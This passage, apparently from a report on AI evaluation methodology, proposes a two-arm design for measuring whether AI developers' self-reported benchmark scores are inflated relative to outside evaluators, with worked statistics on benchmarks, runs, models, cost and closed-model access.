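Before anyone received an AI model to test, the organiser would publish the statistical model, the priors, the treatment of failed requests and the size of offset it would consider negligible. Evaluators could look for bugs together after submitting their results, as the institutes did in the pilot. The original scores would remain the main result, because a bug that an evaluator finds only by comparing its results with others' would have affected its scores in ordinary use.

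### What the difference between the arms shows

Suppose a developer scores its own model at 84% with its usual practice and 79% with the prescribed harness, while outside evaluators average 80% and 78%. The developer's offset is 4 points in the usual-practice arm and 1 point in the prescribed arm. The 3-point difference between these offsets comes from the developer choosing different prompts, settings and scaffold from the outside evaluators. The remaining point could come from the developer's hardware, its execution or a departure from the instructions.

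The developer's runs of other companies' models show whether those choices raise every model's scores. If its usual-practice offset is also 4 points on those models, the developer is good at getting high scores or marks leniently, whichever company made the model. If the offset is 1 point on those models, the own-model effect is 3 points.

If an offset appeared only in the usual-practice arm, readers should not compare the developer's published scores directly with other evaluators' scores, but the offset would not be evidence of cheating. An equally large offset in both arms would be more worrying, because differences in declared settings couldn't explain it. The organiser could then look for the cause in the transcripts.

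The prescribed harness may suit some models better than others. In the third joint exercise, one model's Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other was less sensitive. (Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their key findings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also identifies it as Model F.) A poor choice of temperature would make the prescribed arm unreliable for judging which model is better, but it wouldn't bias the comparison of evaluators, because each model would face the same disadvantage in every evaluator's runs.

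### More benchmarks or more runs

Suppose a developer's offset varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the random error in each measured difference has a standard error of 0.6 points, about the same as in the earlier 198-item example. With ten benchmarks, the standard error of the average offset is

√((3² + 0.6²)/10) = 0.97 points.

The variation between benchmarks contributes 9 to the sum in the brackets. The random error contributes 0.36, and it is the only part that more runs can reduce.

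| Benchmarks | Standard error of the average offset | With four times as many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Doubling the number of benchmarks reduces the standard error much more than quadrupling the number of runs on each benchmark. It also costs half as much if a run costs the same on every benchmark.

These figures apply to the developer's average offset across benchmarks similar to the ten in the test. For the average on those ten benchmarks alone, the standard error is 0.6/√10, or 0.19 points. A comparison could therefore establish precisely that a developer's scores were 1 point too high on ten particular benchmarks without showing that they would be too high on others.

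With ten benchmarks, the analyst must estimate the 3-point variation from only ten values, so the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points. If the organiser had declared average offsets within ±3 points negligible, the test could confirm a negligible offset only if the estimate was within about 0.8 points of zero. With 20 benchmarks, the interval narrows to ±1.4 points, so the test could confirm a negligible offset if the estimate was within 1.6 points of zero.

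More runs are worthwhile when a benchmark is expensive to set up. Let F be the cost of setting up a benchmark, measured in runs, c the variance of the difference when each side does one run, and s the standard deviation of the offset between benchmarks. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per benchmark is

√(F × c)/s.

In the 198-item example, c is about 4. If setting up a benchmark takes the same resources as 20 runs, the best number of runs is √80/3, or about three. Intercode's scores are much noisier, with c about 50, so its best number is about ten.

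The number of models also matters, especially for the own-model effect. Suppose a developer's offset varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, because of accidents such as an unusually good prompt for one model. With one model from each of the four developers, this variation alone gives the own-model effect a standard error of √(4/1 + 4/3), or 2.3 points. With two models from each, the standard error falls to √(4/2 + 4/6), or 1.6 points.

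The outside evaluators also have offsets. If these have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of six evaluators has a standard error of 2/√6, or 0.82 points. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of a developer's average offset from 0.97 to 1.27 points. It doesn't affect comparisons between developers, because the evaluators' average is the reference for all of them.

### Cost and closed models

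Multiple-choice benchmarks take little compute, since eight runs of 198 questions require 1,584 answers. Agent evaluations take far more. The third exercise's baseline allowed up to 119 × 10 × 2.5 million tokens, or about 3 billion per model. With eight models and two arms, each evaluator could use up to 48 billion tokens on those two benchmarks.

In Seah and colleagues' results, almost all successes came within the first million tokens, so a lower token limit would have saved compute and lost few successes. More capable models would need a higher limit, however, because a limit that is too low can itself create differences between evaluators, as it did on GSM8K. The uncertainty in success rates levelled off after about five attempts, but in a comparison on the same tasks, making ten independent attempts instead of five still reduces the standard error by 29%.

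The organiser could also run the usual-practice arm first and add the prescribed arm only if a developer's offset exceeded a threshold set in advance. This would follow advice from France's evaluation institute, as summarised by UK AISI, to first ask which results would change a decision and to start with light tests.

Open-weight models avoid most access problems, but a developer may take less care with them than with its main products. OpenAI, for example, may handle gpt-oss differently from its closed models. Outside evaluators have to run closed models on the developer's servers and can't verify that they are testing the same model. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public interface, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Without such an arrangement, an evaluator might record blocked requests as failures.

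A partial solution for closed models is to fix a dated version and have everyone, including the developer's staff, use the public interface in the prescribed arm. The developer could use its internal access in the usual-practice arm. The difference between the arms would then include any advantage from internal access.

### Developers who know they are being compared

A developer that knows about the comparison may check its runs more carefully than usual, choose more conventional settings, or build a special harness to get the highest scores, so the measured offset could be smaller or larger than the developer's usual one. Because everyone must report every run, a developer also cannot publish only its best result. The usual-practice arm therefore measures how a developer runs benchmarks but not how it selects scores for a launch.

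Laboratories are also tempted to take special care over proficiency samples, so some schemes hide these samples among routine work. Disguising models from AI developers would be difficult. An organiser could give a model a code name, but its developer might recognise it from its answers, and the own-model effect can only be measured on models the developer made.

Records from before the comparison are a better check. Developers could agree to hand over the complete item-level results of evaluations they ran before the organiser announced the test, including configurations they never published. Outside evaluators would then run the same models on the same items. If a developer's offset was 4 points in its old published scores and 1 point in the new comparison, the unpublished runs would show whether it had selected its best results for publication. If it hadn't, the most likely explanation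 would be that it had changed how it runs evaluations, either because it knew about the test or for unrelated reasons.

A standing scheme could reduce this ambiguity. After each launch, the organiser would choose a few of the developer's reported benchmarks at random and request the records. The developer wouldn't know in advance which scores the organiser would check, so it would have to take the same care with all of them.
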